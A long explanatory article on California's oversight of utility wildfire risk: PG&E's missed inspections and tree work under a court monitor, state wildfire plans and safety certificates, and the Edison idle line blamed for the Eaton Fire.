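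PG&E also had a target for system hardening, which means replacing or burying lines to make them less likely to start fires. In mid-2019 it began to count lines it was rebuilding after wildfires burned them, including some in the area of the Camp Fire. Without those miles, it would have missed the target in both 2019 and 2020. The rebuilt lines were presumably safer than the old ones, but PG&E had to replace them anyway, and their locations were determined by where fires had burned.

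PG&E said in its defense that 2019 was the first year of a huge expansion. It had brought in 6,000 workers and inspected its whole electrical system in six months, a third of the usual time, according to NBC Bay Area. That may explain 2019, but PG&E's choice of which miles to work on got worse in 2020. It fixed the problem quickly once its new chief risk officer addressed it that fall and set up a committee to review where crews would work. By the fall of 2021, 82.8% of the year's completed miles were in the riskiest 10%.

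### Worn hooks near the Camp Fire tower

PG&E made a similar mistake with its transmission towers. It had planned to climb 967 towers in high-threat areas by August 31, 2020, before the worst of the fire season, but climbed none. By the same date it had climbed about 1,000 towers in lower-risk areas. Filip blamed human error, poor oversight and miscommunication, and PG&E promised to finish the climbs by Thanksgiving.

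PG&E could miss damage or fail to report it even after climbing a tower. It had used climbers and drones to inspect towers on its Cresta-Rio Oso line, which passes about 200 feet from where the hook broke and started the Camp Fire. A consultant working for fire victims then photographed the hooks with a telephoto lens, and Alsup saw substantial wear in the pictures. "How come you missed this?" he asked PG&E's lawyers at a hearing, according to NBC Bay Area.

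One lawyer answered that inspection "is a human process" and said PG&E planned to replace the hooks. Another, Kevin Orsini, said the inspectors might have missed the wear or judged it too slight to act on. Alsup suspected they had missed it. Better cameras or closer inspections might help inspectors who can't see the wear, but not those who see it and think it is acceptable. Alsup's August 2020 order dealt partly with the judgment problem by requiring PG&E to replace such parts in high-threat areas within 90 days once they had lost close to half their metal.

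Filip's team later checked PG&E's inspections by looking at the same aerial photographs the company's inspectors had used, because climbing towers or flying drones would have been unsafe for the team. It found something the inspectors had missed on 83% of the steel structures in its sample in 2020 and on 47% in 2021. Most of these misses were minor, such as not recording a nearby road, and some occurred because the pictures were too poor to judge from. But the 2020 review also found 17 cases of hooks or similar hardware in poor condition and 13 of worn hanger plates, the two kinds of part that had rubbed together on tower 27/222.

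Inspections of distribution poles seem to have worsened while the tree work improved. The team found physical problems that inspectors had missed on 12% of the poles it rechecked in 2019 and 27% in 2021, with more than 1,600 poles in each sample. Few needed immediate attention. Filip thought PG&E's criteria for pole damage might be unclear or its training inadequate.

### What PG&E changed

PG&E rarely disputed what Filip's team saw. Filip (2019) told Alsup that the company acknowledged its record-keeping problems, and PG&E said the findings on missed trees matched its own reviews. That September it announced a competency test for every tree inspector and said anyone who failed three times would be removed from the project. It sent a second set of inspectors and another crew over the same lines before the final verification. It locked some database fields so inspectors couldn't change who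 had entered what and when, and planned random inspections of lines that had already passed.

The random inspections were probably the most useful change, because PG&E could keep doing them after Filip left. By 2021, its internal quality team was finding about the same percentage of missed trees on routine work as Filip's team. That is good evidence that a company can check itself accurately, though an outsider was checking the same work at the time.

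Probation ended in January 2022, and PG&E, Alsup and Filip disagreed about what it had achieved. PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) described the grid as "fundamentally safer", partly thanks to Filip and the court. In *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), Alsup called the company "a continuing menace to California". Filip saw sustained progress in gas but inadequate results in electricity. PG&E equipment had been linked to at least one catastrophic wildfire every year since 2017, and he urged the state to consider whether its rules and targets were good enough.

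### The CPUC's enhanced oversight

By then the CPUC had acted on one of Filip's complaints. When it approved PG&E's bankruptcy plan in 2020, it created a six-step process for tightening its control of the company. Step 1 requires a corrective action plan and extra reports. At Step 3 the CPUC appoints an outside monitor, and at the last step PG&E could lose its license to operate. Commissioner Clifford Rechtschaffen said he knew of no other state commission with such a process, Utility Dive reported.

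The CPUC placed PG&E in Step 1 in April 2021 because less than 5% of the enhanced tree work in 2020 was on the 20 lines PG&E ranked as most dangerous, according to a draft of the CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021). State staff could work this out without visiting any trees, by comparing PG&E's list of risky lines with its list of finished work. They still had trouble with the lists, and the Wildfire Safety Division's *Audit Report* (2021) on this work examines inconsistencies between the rankings PG&E submitted in September, December and January.

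PG&E left Step 1 on December 1, 2022, after the CPUC found that it had completed its 14 corrective actions and was working on its riskiest lines. PG&E has since ended the enhanced program, leaving about 416,000 trees that inspectors had listed but crews had not yet dealt with. It aims to remove or reassess them all by 2030.

Many of those trees may not need removing. In a pilot project in one county, qualified arborists reassessed 8,946 of them and recommended taking 56% off the list. Filip's team had mainly counted dangerous trees that inspectors missed, but inspectors can also list safe trees by mistake, which wastes money and crew time that PG&E could spend on the dangerous ones.

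### The Independent Safety Monitor

The CPUC also wanted someone to continue part of Filip's work, so it ordered PG&E to hire an Independent Safety Monitor for five years, rejecting the company's request for a shorter period, according to RTO Insider's *independent safety monitor (ISM)* page. PG&E signed a contract with the consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners in January 2022.

The firm is less independent than Filip was. It chooses what to examine in consultation with the CPUC, but its contract is with PG&E. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2022) explains that the firm's role does not include suggesting solutions or ranking problems by risk. Filip did both, and a judge could turn his suggestions into orders.

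The monitor's most recent findings on trees are encouraging. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 through March 2026, records hazardous trees or branches too close to the line in seven of 4,057 assessments, or 0.2%, compared with 1.6% in the previous six months. Some of the drop may come from where the firm's staff looked. The firm still found tree projects in places with few or no trees. PG&E answered that it chooses these places partly because a fire there would do great harm, so even a few trees matter. One PG&E program now has a target for trees dealt with instead of miles covered, so miles without trees don't count toward it.

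PG&E's review teams canceled 37,309 repair orders on distribution lines in 2025, often because they decided that no repair was necessary. The firm also visited 30 poles with canceled orders and agreed with every decision. These poles weren't a random sample, because the firm concentrated on woodpecker damage. Even if they had been, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, or more than 3,000 orders.

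It also reviewed the files for 33 canceled higher-priority orders. PG&E had canceled one because a crew had supposedly found the work complete, but the firm could find no photograph of the new pole. PG&E sent someone to look, found the damaged pole still there and reopened the order.

For another check, the firm visited 400 structures with open repair orders, favoring older orders. It asked PG&E to look again at 19, and PG&E raised the priority of five, all with orders from 2019 to 2021. Favoring older orders was a sensible way to find poles that had deteriorated while awaiting repair, but it means that the 1.25% of structures with a raised priority is not an estimate for all open orders.

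PG&E now plans a much better test of its inspection methods. The firm had repeatedly found problems from the ground that aerial photographs didn't show, such as exposed grounding wires near the base of a pole. PG&E says it will inspect the same 20,000 poles from the ground and from the air, without either group of inspectors knowing the other's findings, and have a third party compare the two sets of results.

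In June 2021 PG&E identified a badly installed clamp and set a repair deadline of June 2022. Its inspectors returned in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and reported no change each time. The repair order was still open when the clamp failed in 2025 and started a fire.

Fires from PG&E equipment have nonetheless become less common and less destructive. The company recorded 879 ignitions in 2025, down from 1,382 in 2021, and its fires have killed nobody and destroyed no buildings in the past three years. Better inspections may have helped, but in 2021 PG&E also began using settings that cut power very quickly when something touches a line, including a tree that an inspector missed. It credits its fast shutoff programs with preventing about 65% of ignitions, though they also cause more outages.

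## Wildfire plans written by utilities and approved by the state

PG&E's target of 1,800 miles of enhanced tree work in 2020 came from a plan that the company wrote and the state approved. The approved plan also helped PG&E get a state safety certification, which could save it billions of dollars after a large fire. In 2022, the California State Auditor found that the state had certified the three largest utilities for 2020 despite serious deficiencies in their plans.

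### How a plan leads to a certificate

SB 901, passed in 2018, required each utility to submit a wildfire mitigation plan to the CPUC every year for approval. AB 1054, passed in 2019 while PG&E was bankrupt, created the certificates, a fund to help pay for fire damage, and a Wildfire Safety Division inside the CPUC to review the plans. The division became Energy Safety in July 2021 and kept its director and staff, so the State Auditor uses one name for both.

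A utility's plan describes how it will trim trees, inspect and replace equipment, and decide when to shut off power in high winds. Energy Safety can demand changes before approving the plan. Approval is no defense if the utility breaks other rules, according to the text of the law on FindLaw.

Each utility also answers a survey about how advanced it is at tasks such as assessing fire risk. Energy Safety uses the answers in what it calls a maturity model. The agency told the State Auditor that it had judged whether each 2020 plan was "appropriate for that utility at that point in time". This seems fair to small companies, which probably can't model fire risk as well as Edison can, but it also meant a company that was behind could win approval for a weaker plan. The state relied partly on the company's own answers to know how far behind it was.

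The utility must report by the end of March on how well it followed the previous year's plan. It must also hire an independent evaluator from a list the state publishes by March 1. The evaluator's report is due on July 1, so a firm hired from a new list has at most four months to check a year's work. Energy Safety expects evaluators to check a sample of the finished work. It directs the evaluators, but the utility signs their contract and can pass the cost on to customers. Energy Safety must consider the evaluators' findings but doesn't have to accept them.

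The Public Advocates Office (Cal Advocates), which represents utility customers before the CPUC, was worried about these contracts. Its *Comments on Proposed IE List* (2021) asked the state to bar evaluators from doing other wildfire-plan work for the same utility for a set period afterward. An evaluator that hopes to win consulting work from a utility has a reason to go easy on it.

Energy Safety then has 18 months from the utility's report to finish its own review. It also sends out inspectors, so the state does not rely on paperwork alone. In its first two years, it carried out more than 14,000 inspection activities and told utilities to correct more than 500 defects and violations.

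The certificate has a separate and much faster timetable. Energy Safety must issue one if the utility documents that it meets seven requirements. Two are that it has an approved plan and is carrying it out. The other five concern how the company is run, such as having a safety committee on its board and an approved way of tying executives' pay to safety. The utility files quarterly reports to show that it is carrying out its plan. Under the current law, as published on Counsel Stack, Energy Safety has to audit a statement in these reports only if it has reason to doubt that statement.

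A certificate lasts 12 months, and the law provides no way to revoke it, according to Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*. The FAQ also warns that holding a certificate doesn't mean a utility has done everything possible to prevent fires, or even that it is fully complying with its plan.

### What a certificate is worth

After a utility pays for fire damage under inverse condemnation, it can ask the CPUC to let it charge customers for the cost. The CPUC agrees if the company acted as a reasonable utility would have, given the information available at the time.

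Normally, the company has to prove that it acted reasonably. If it held a certificate when the fire started, the CPUC presumes that it acted reasonably unless someone raises "serious doubt", according to FindLaw. If someone does, the company has to prove it. A draft of the CPUC's *Resolution M-4851* (2021) calls this standard "a less stringent burden of proof".

The presumption would probably not help much after a fire like the Camp Fire, where investigators had a visibly worn hook as evidence. It could matter more when the cause is unclear and most of the evidence is in the utility's own files, because a consumer group may not know which records to ask for. A utility that never inspected a tower closely could also argue that it had no information about the damage, though its opponents would reply that a reasonable utility would have looked.

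The certificate also limits how much a utility may have to repay the Wildfire Fund. The fund gets its money from utilities, charges on customers' bills and a state loan, and is meant to be able to pay about $21 billion in claims. It covers a utility's claims in a year above $1 billion or the amount of insurance the utility has to carry, whichever is greater. If the CPUC decides that the utility acted unreasonably, the utility must pay the fund back, up to the certificate's limit.

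Suppose a fire causes $10 billion in claims and the utility has $1 billion of insurance. The fund pays the other $9 billion. The CPUC then finds that the utility acted unreasonably and rejects the whole cost. Without a certificate, the utility owes the fund $9 billion. With a certificate and a cap of, say, $4 billion, it owes only $4 billion, and the fund loses the other $5 billion. The cap does not apply if the fund's administrator finds that the utility consciously or willfully disregarded other people's rights and safety.

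A cap has good reasons behind it. Lenders will charge a utility more to borrow money for safer lines if they think a fire could bankrupt it. CPUC's *SB 254 Study Information and Recommendations* (2026) also criticizes the wider liability system for treating utilities as solely responsible for the damage. But a cap weakens a utility's main financial reason to look for its own defects. The state could make up for this by giving certificates only to utilities that do their safety work, but the certificates don't seem to separate careful utilities from careless ones, since every large utility had one by January 2026.

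### Certified despite serious deficiencies

Energy Safety called the most serious flaws in the 2020 plans Class A deficiencies. PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric each had at least one. None of the three had shown how it used its risk models to make decisions, so none could show that it was working on its most dangerous lines first.

Energy Safety gave all three plans "conditional approval", a term the law on these plans does not define. It told the companies to file plans for fixing the deficiencies, found all three of those plans insufficient, and issued the certificates anyway. Its director told the State Auditor that a conditional approval counted as an approval under the law, regardless of the quality of the later filings.

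When Energy Safety certified PG&E in January 2021, it knew that Filip, the court-appointed monitor, had found the company working in the wrong places. Utility Dive reported that the agency also had concerns from its own field inspections and from the investigation into PG&E's possible role in the Zogg Fire, which killed four people in September 2020. Energy Safety mentioned Filip's findings in its letter to PG&E but concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements.

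The law did not let Energy Safety refuse a certificate because a utility had failed to carry out an earlier plan. The agency could consider whether the utility was carrying out its current plan, but this was hard to judge partway through the year. The director said that the pace of work varied and that she didn't expect a utility to finish a quarter of it every three months. Still, Energy Safety could arguably have refused PG&E the certificate because the company had missed tower inspections in its 2020 plan, the latest one the state had approved.

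The State Auditor also looked at how much of the grid the utilities had made safer. The six utilities reported "hardening" 1,540 miles of line in 2020, and they had nearly 40,000 miles of bare wire in areas with a high fire threat. Even if every hardened mile had replaced bare wire there, the utilities would have replaced only 4% of it. At that rate, replacing all of it would take about 26 years.

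This doesn't prove the utilities were stalling. Covering a mile of bare wire cost about $700,000 in 2020, so covering all of it would cost about $28 billion, much of which customers would probably pay. But a utility can fix only a small part of its system each year, so which part it fixes first matters a great deal.

PG&E's 2021 plan shows how a loosely worded target can hide a poor choice of where to work. The company promised to harden 180 miles and to do 80% of the work in places that were at high risk of fire, had already burned or were prone to power shutoffs. By November, only 36.5 of the 168 miles it had finished (22%) were in high-risk areas. PG&E may still have been on course to meet its target, because the state had approved a definition that counted the other two kinds of place too.

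Even the mileage figures are uncertain, because they come from the utilities. Their quarterly reports listed 1,540 miles for 2020, but their map data showed only 628 miles for the 12 months from July 2020. The periods overlap by only six months, but the gap is still large. Bear Valley Electric Service and PacifiCorp reported no bare wire, but they put 82% and 58% of their lines, respectively, in an "other" category that included lines with no description. The true amount of bare wire could therefore be well above 40,000 miles.

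When utilities ask to charge customers for extra wildfire work, they must also certify that the CPUC has not already approved the money elsewhere. A contractor hired by the CPUC questioned nearly $2.5 billion of the three largest utilities' spending under their 2019 and 2020 plans, finding that customers had already paid for the work or that the companies needed to document it better. The utilities disputed many of the findings and said they did not intend to claim some of the costs. Under AB 1054, the CPUC can penalize a utility up to three times the usual amount for requesting the same money twice, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

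### A verdict on 2020 that came in 2023

On February 24, Energy Safety (2023) announced that PG&E had not substantially complied with its 2020 plan. The certificate for 2020 had expired more than a year earlier. The table shows how the reviews and certificates overlapped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | The state conditionally approves PG&E's 2020 plan |
| January 2021 | The state issues PG&E's 2020 certificate |
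| March 2021 | PG&E files its own report on the 2020 plan |
| January 2022 | The state issues PG&E another certificate |
| June 2022 | A state audit finds that PG&E did not fully meet its 2020 tree-work commitments |
| February 2023 | The state finds that PG&E did not substantially comply with the 2020 plan |
| October 2023 | A state audit finds problems in nine of 20 parts of PG&E's 2021 tree work |
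| January 2024 | The state issues PG&E another certificate |

In February 2023, Energy Safety found that PG&E had missed targets and had also shown "an inability to track, update, verify, and report data accurately". This is a serious problem because the system relies on quarterly reports from the utility to show that it is carrying out its plan. PacifiCorp failed its review too, partly because of persistent problems with its data. The other six companies passed, including Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric.

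Eleven months later, Energy Safety (2024) certified PG&E again for documenting the seven requirements. The 2020 finding could not have prevented this, because only the current plan counts under the law.

The state caused part of the delay. PG&E filed its *Annual Report on Compliance for 2020 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2021) on March 31, and Energy Safety took nearly 23 months to issue its final decision, though the law allowed 18. It took almost as long on the 2022 plan. Its decision on the 2021 plan came in September 2024, 32 months after that year ended.

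Audit findings are hard to act on when they come late. After the October 2023 audit, Energy Safety (2023) gave PG&E ten business days to correct problems, including incomplete tree work and inspections from 2021. PG&E could find missing paperwork in that time, but it would have to inspect the trees again because they had been growing for two years.

Later verdicts on PG&E were better, though its 2021 results were mixed. PG&E wrote in its *Annual Report on Compliance for 2022 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2023) that it had "substantially complied". Energy Safety (2025) found that PG&E had completed 129 of 139 activities, failed on eight and given too little information on two. Seven of the eight failures involved trees. For 2023, Energy Safety found that PG&E had met 58 of its 60 targets and that the two misses had not hindered its efforts to reduce fire risk.

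PG&E probably did improve, but these scores show only roughly how much. They count activities or targets, and PG&E had proposed the targets. In 2020 it beat its target for miles of tree work but did most of that work in less risky places.

### Whether to refuse a weak plan

The State Auditor wanted Energy Safety to stop approving plans that did not show how a utility would prioritize its riskiest lines. It recommended treating this omission as a "critical issue," a category Energy Safety already used for flaws that a utility had to fix before approval.

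Energy Safety replied that models of fire risk were still new, and that insisting on a "gold standard" nobody had developed yet would have forced it to reject plans for years. It argued that this would have stopped utilities from making incremental progress and left the state with no promises to hold them to. As an example of what it had achieved by approving imperfect plans, it said that PG&E had rebuilt its risk model between 2020 and 2021, and that Energy Safety had made the company revise its 2021 plan to explain the new model.

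The State Auditor answered that it had never asked for a gold standard. It wanted plans to show where the work would happen, so that Energy Safety could later check whether the utility had done it in the right places. The auditor added that Energy Safety had approved PG&E's 2021 plan even though the company had not shown that it was properly prioritizing line replacement and hardening.

The State Auditor has the stronger argument. A utility can say where it plans to work, and why, even if its risk model is crude. The law also kept an approved plan in force until the state approved the next one, so rejecting a new plan would not have left a utility without commitments. Energy Safety is right that holding a company to an outdated plan could delay some improvements, but it could have avoided most of the delay by sending the new plan back for revision, as it did with part of PG&E's 2021 plan.

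The State Auditor and Energy Safety also disagreed about whether a utility's past performance should affect its certificate. The Auditor wanted the Legislature to require that a utility's latest completed review show it had substantially carried out its plan. Energy Safety objected that the certificate was meant to encourage future investment and that the latest review would cover work from two or three years earlier. That concern is fair, but faster reviews would reduce it, and even an old review is some evidence of whether a company keeps its promises.

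Energy Safety said it had other ways to hold utilities accountable, including referring them to the CPUC for penalties. The State Auditor doubted that referrals would work, given the CPUC's record of not penalizing violations found in its own audits.

### What the state changed

Energy Safety made two improvements before the State Auditor's report came out. Starting in 2021, it required utilities to fix critical issues before it approved their plans. It also required them to explain in their 2022 plans how their risk models affected their choice of where to work.

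Energy Safety refused to make that explanation a condition of approval. The California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses* reproduces four identically worded replies from Energy Safety between May 2022 and March 2024. In each, Energy Safety maintained that the existing process already makes utilities concentrate their work where the fire risk is greatest. The State Auditor pointed out that Energy Safety's own reviews of the 2020 and 2021 plans contradicted this.

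As of October 2022, the Legislature had not acted on the recommendation about past performance, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses*. It amended the certificate law in 2025 but still did not require a favorable review of past work. The document is now called a "certificate" instead of a "safety certification", so people are less likely to mistake it for proof that a utility is safe.

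Under other recent changes, the utility's annual compliance report is now a "self-evaluation report", according to Counsel Stack. The state also has more discretion over audits. Under the old law, Energy Safety had to audit a utility's tree work promptly after the utility reported finishing a substantial part of it. Now it "may" audit the work after the year ends. This could let its staff concentrate on the worst problems, but it could also leave the tree work unaudited in some years.

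### Fires since 2020

Ignitions from PG&E's equipment fell by 36% between 2021 and 2025. The wildfire plans may have contributed, but the timing suggests that much of the drop came from the company's fast shutoff settings. PG&E introduced them on 11,500 miles of line in July 2021 and reported about 46% fewer ignitions in high-threat areas than the average for the previous three years. All six utilities were expected to include such settings in their plans for 2022, so PG&E seems to have adopted its most effective measure before putting it in a plan.

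In a little over three months, the settings caused nearly 600 unplanned outages, which affected more than 650,000 customers and lasted an average of more than 17 hours per customer.

The state's assessment of 2021 was less favorable than PG&E's figure. Energy Safety (2024) found that the company had completed most of the activities in its plan but missed two objectives, including reducing the potential for ignitions. In July 2021, while PG&E held a valid certificate, one of its lines started the Dixie Fire, which burned about 963,000 acres and was the second-largest fire in the state's records.

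The number of ignitions is also a poor guide to how much damage they do. CAL FIRE recorded 297 electrical power fires in 2018, which burned 247,000 acres, and 335 in 2020, which burned 59,000 acres. Wind, dry vegetation and where a fire starts can matter more than the number of fires, so a utility that prevents hundreds of small fires could still cause a disastrous one.

Utilities also supply the ignition data, and the CPUC requires it only from the three largest. When the State Auditor mapped the 3,550 fires these companies had reported from 2015 through 2020, the Camp Fire was missing. PG&E had left it out of its 2018 report because the investigation was still open, and the CPUC didn't add it to its data until the State Auditor pointed out the omission.

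## The Eaton Fire and a power line idle since 1971

Southern California Edison had a better record with the state than PG&E, and its 2020 wildfire plan passed the review that PG&E's failed. On the evening of January 7, 2025, during a windstorm, one of Edison's transmission towers started the Eaton Fire, which killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses in and around Altadena. The line on that tower had last carried power in 1971. Wildfire plans and safety certificates had been in place for more than five years when the fire started, but they did not prevent it.

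### How a dead line can arc

The tower stands on a ridge above Eaton Canyon, close to two others that carry live lines. It belongs to Edison's Mesa-Sylmar line, which is about a century old. Edison had disconnected the line from the grid but left the wires up.

A wire can carry current without a connection to a power source. Alternating current in a live line produces a changing magnetic field, and that field drives current through any nearby wire that forms part of a closed loop. This is called induction. An idle line forms a loop if it is grounded in two places, because the earth completes the circuit. Utilities ground idle lines so that voltage doesn't build up on them and electrocute someone.

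The voltage induced in the idle line is proportional to the current in the live lines, so ten times the current induces ten times the voltage. Normally this voltage may do no harm, but a short circuit, or fault, can greatly increase the current for a moment. If the idle line has a loose or corroded connection, the induced current may then jump the gap as an arc hot enough to melt metal.

Some early evidence fit this explanation. Edison told the CPUC that a fault several miles away had increased the current in its four active lines through the canyon around when the fire started. It shut those lines down within hours. When it switched them back on 12 days later, workers saw a small white flash each time near the idle tower and one of its neighbors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison towers in the Altadena fire zone had known 'ignition risk'* (2025). Switching on a line can cause a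 brief surge, so flashes would be expected from induction, but they don't prove what happened on the night of the fire.

Other early evidence was less clear. In a letter to the CPUC on February 6, 2025, Edison wrote that pictures of the tower did not show obvious signs of arcing. In the same letter, Edison described possible arcing and damage on grounding equipment at the end of the idle line, affecting two of its three wires. Los Angeles County officials pointed to this passage, which the local news site HeySoCal quoted.

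### What the investigators concluded

The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026) announced on August 4, after 18 months of work with CAL FIRE, that investigators had officially attributed the fire to "electrical arcing events" on the out-of-service tower. ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026) reported that two arcs occurred in quick succession and burning material fell to the ground, igniting dry grass and brush within 12 seconds.

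Lieff Cabraser's *Official Cal Fire Report Blames Edison for Eaton Fire* (2026) reports that the investigators used video, laboratory tests and an analysis of the metal to trace hot metal particles to one fitting, the tower's southwest "conductor paddle". Lieff Cabraser is a law firm that represents people suing over the fire.

Insurance companies suing Edison make a similar case. They matched two faults recorded that night by Edison's own equipment to two flashes caught on camera at the tower, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Rejects Blame for LA Fire Tied to Tower Idle Since 1971* (2026). It would be a major coincidence if something else had started the fire in the same place seconds later.

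The finding that the tower caused the fire does not settle whether Edison was careless. Los Angeles County redacted the reports before publishing them, partly because its district attorney is still reviewing the evidence.

### Edison's position

Edison has moved slowly toward accepting that its equipment caused the fire. In early 2025 Raj Roy, a vice president, said the company was not seeing the usual evidence of a utility-caused fire. By October, chief executive Pedro Pizarro considered it likely that investigators could link the equipment to the fire, according to Bloomberg's *Edison's Equipment 'Likely' to Be Deemed Cause of LA Fire* (2025). He was also confident that Edison could make a "good faith showing" that it had acted as a reasonable utility would.

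In July 2026, days before the official report, Edison told investors that its equipment likely "was" associated with the ignition, where its previous quarterly filing had said "could have been". Pizarro explained that "no other viable alternatives have appeared", according to Claims Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026). *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked* (Stone, 2026), published the day after the official report, covers his view that the exact mechanism might remain unknown.

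Those statements are compatible, because investigators can know that a tower arced without knowing why the current jumped at that fitting on that night. But Edison cannot be sure it has fixed the problem on its other idle lines until it knows why the tower arced.

In July 2026, Edison asked a Los Angeles judge not to hold it liable for property damage under inverse condemnation, which makes a utility pay even if it was not at fault. Edison argues that the doctrine covers only property in public use, and that this line had served no customers since 1971. It also disputes how the line became energized and contends that overgrown brush and water system failures may have added to the damage. In other lawsuits, it has accused county agencies of sending evacuation warnings too late. Eighteen of the 19 people who died were in west Altadena, so late warnings may well have cost lives, but they have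 no bearing on how the fire started.

Edison can accept that its tower probably started the fire and still contest the legal doctrine without contradicting itself. Its argument about public use is harder to reconcile with its reason for keeping the line. Roy said Edison maintained its idle lines because they "may have potential use" in the future, which presumably means use by the public. If the court accepts the argument, a utility could face less liability for an old line it leaves standing than for one it uses. The insurers call the argument "fatally flawed" and say it misreads earlier wildfire cases.

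### What Edison planned and what it inspected

In its 2023 wildfire plan, Edison told the state that transmission lines "generally have a lower risk of ignition" than distribution lines, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Edison Neglected Aging Lines*. The newspaper found that Edison had spent heavily on distribution lines while falling behind on its planned transmission work and inspections.

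Edison may have been right that transmission lines start fewer fires, but the Camp Fire and the deadly 2019 Saddleridge Fire, which was in Edison's territory, both began on transmission towers. On the night of the Eaton Fire, a smaller blaze, the Hurst Fire, burned under the same tower as the Saddleridge Fire, according to ArcaMax. A utility that ranks lines by how often they start fires can give too little attention to lines that rarely start one but can destroy a town.

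Four weeks after the Eaton Fire, Southern California Edison (2025) sent Energy Safety its quarterly progress report on the plan. The reported results through December 31, 2024, look good. Edison had completed 32 of the year's 37 activities and described all 53 of its objectives as "on track". The five unfinished activities involved covered or buried lines, equipment that limits fault currents, and inspection software.

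The letter's only mention of idle facilities concerns a report that the safety committee of Edison's board received on December 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the fire. The report covered risks to the public from vandalism, "dig-ins" (people hitting buried lines) and idle facilities. Edison listed it under public safety, not wildfire safety. The directors therefore heard that idle equipment could be dangerous, but possibly not that it could start a fire.

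Roy told state lawmakers that Edison inspected and maintained the idle line regularly. The Los Angeles Times found some of the inspection results in records Edison had filed with the state. In May 2024 an aerial inspection flagged the hardware on an idle tower about 400 yards from where the fire later began. Edison gave the problem its highest priority, which calls for immediate action. Workers visited the same day and decided the tower needed no repairs, according to Roy, but nobody closed the work order. Six other work orders on the idle line were also open at the end of 2024, with descriptions as short as "Connector" and "Insulator".

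These records show that Edison inspected the line, but not whether anyone had looked closely at the fitting that arced. A repair crew may have been right to dismiss the aerial finding, or may have missed something. An outsider would have to see photographs or visit the tower to tell, as with PG&E's canceled repair orders.

Edison has kept evidence about the Eaton Fire confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Their homes burned in the Eaton fire* (2026). Loretta Lynch, a former president of the CPUC, believes the company is misusing attorney-client privilege and court protective orders. She warned that this could keep evidence of negligence out of a future state hearing on Edison's conduct. Any company facing so many lawsuits would guard its internal investigation, but the state then has to judge Edison without some of the best evidence.

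A valid safety certification would also help Edison at that hearing, because the CPUC would start by presuming that the company had acted reasonably. Edison probably held one on January 7. It filed its February letter under the state's docket for 2024 certifications, and *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters* (Petersen, 2026) reported that the company expects to pay for little or none of the damage under state law. Neither fact is conclusive, but the certification's date of issue would settle the question.

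### A missed hazard or a missing category

Several things had to go wrong for the fire to start, and better inspections would have helped with only some of them.

| Hazard | What Edison knew before the fire | What might have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brush at two neighboring towers | Flagged it in June 2023 as an ignition risk | Finishing the work on time |
| Hardware on an idle tower 400 yards away | Flagged it in May 2024 and dismissed it the same day | A second opinion, if the first was wrong |
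| A possible defect in the fitting that arced | Unclear | A closer inspection, if the defect was visible |
| Current induced by a fault on live lines | Unclear | Better grounding, or taking the wires down |

The simplest failure was not clearing brush that inspectors had already seen. In June 2023 Edison created an order for weed abatement at one of the live towers, a few dozen feet from the idle one. Six days later it created another to clear vegetation at the base of the third tower. Both orders were still open 18 months later, a year past the state's six-month deadline. Edison said it should have given them a lower priority because a state rule on vegetation did not apply to them. Clearing the brush might not have prevented the fire, since the burning metal came from or near the tower in between and the wind was strong.

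Edison's targets would not have exposed the problem. Its 2024 plan called for inspecting and clearing 63,700 structures, and Edison did not list that activity among the five it had failed to complete. The target may not have included these towers. Even if it did, a company could clear tens of thousands of structures and still leave brush around one of the most dangerous ones.

The fitting is harder to classify. If it was visibly loose or corroded before the fire, Edison's inspectors missed a hazard much as PG&E's missed the worn hook. If it was in good condition and the surge was too strong for it, an inspector could have examined it up close and correctly reported no damage. To find that hazard, an engineer would have had to calculate what a fault on the live lines could do to the idle one.

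Edison does not seem to have finished that kind of analysis. In July 2025, it told Energy Safety that it was evaluating the risk from "traveling faults", which release their energy away from where they occur (Fugere, 2025, *Data Request Set OEIS-P-WMP_2025-SCE-014*). These faults travel along connected wires, whereas induction needs no connection, but both require a utility to look for danger miles from the original fault. Edison had also received a warning in 2022 that an emergency shutdown could overload its lines through Eaton Canyon, and it never completed the planned fixes.

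Edison's response to the fire also suggests that a category was missing. It installed more grounding devices on idle lines, which would make little sense if careless inspection had been the only problem. Firehouse's *Changes to Utility Policies Quietly Made after Deadly CA Wildfires* reports that Edison changed its grounding practice within days of its crews inspecting the hillside. Neither Edison nor the CPUC would disclose what the change was, so other utilities with idle lines could not easily learn from it.

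Some of Edison's maintenance staff may have understood the danger of induction, even though the company's wildfire plan gave it little weight. Vyto Babrauskas, a fire scientist, thought Edison had labeled its work orders as ignition risks "precisely because of this induction possibility". But he was inferring this from the records, and brush near any live line is a fire risk even without induction.

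### Idle, de-energized or abandoned

California already had a rule that could have led to the line's removal. The CPUC requires utilities to take down "permanently abandoned" lines so that they don't become a hazard, but Edison never classified this one as abandoned.

Edison explained its categories to Energy Safety in August 2025 (Chy, 2025, *Data Request Set OEIS-P-WMP_2025-SCE-015*). A "deenergized" line is normally in service but is off for maintenance or safety. An "idle" line is out of service but has a potential future use. An "abandoned" line is one that Edison has determined has no foreseeable use and plans to remove. Under these definitions, a line becomes abandoned only when Edison decides to remove it, so the removal rule cannot force the company to remove a line it wants to keep.

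In 2001, the CPUC's staff proposed requiring utilities to remove unused lines unless they could prove a future use, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *California rule change allowed dormant power lines to remain before Eaton fire*. The commission weakened the proposal by 2005 after the utilities lobbied against it. Rachel Peterson, the CPUC's executive director, told lawmakers after the Eaton Fire that utilities had no deadline for removing even abandoned lines, though they had a general duty to operate safely.

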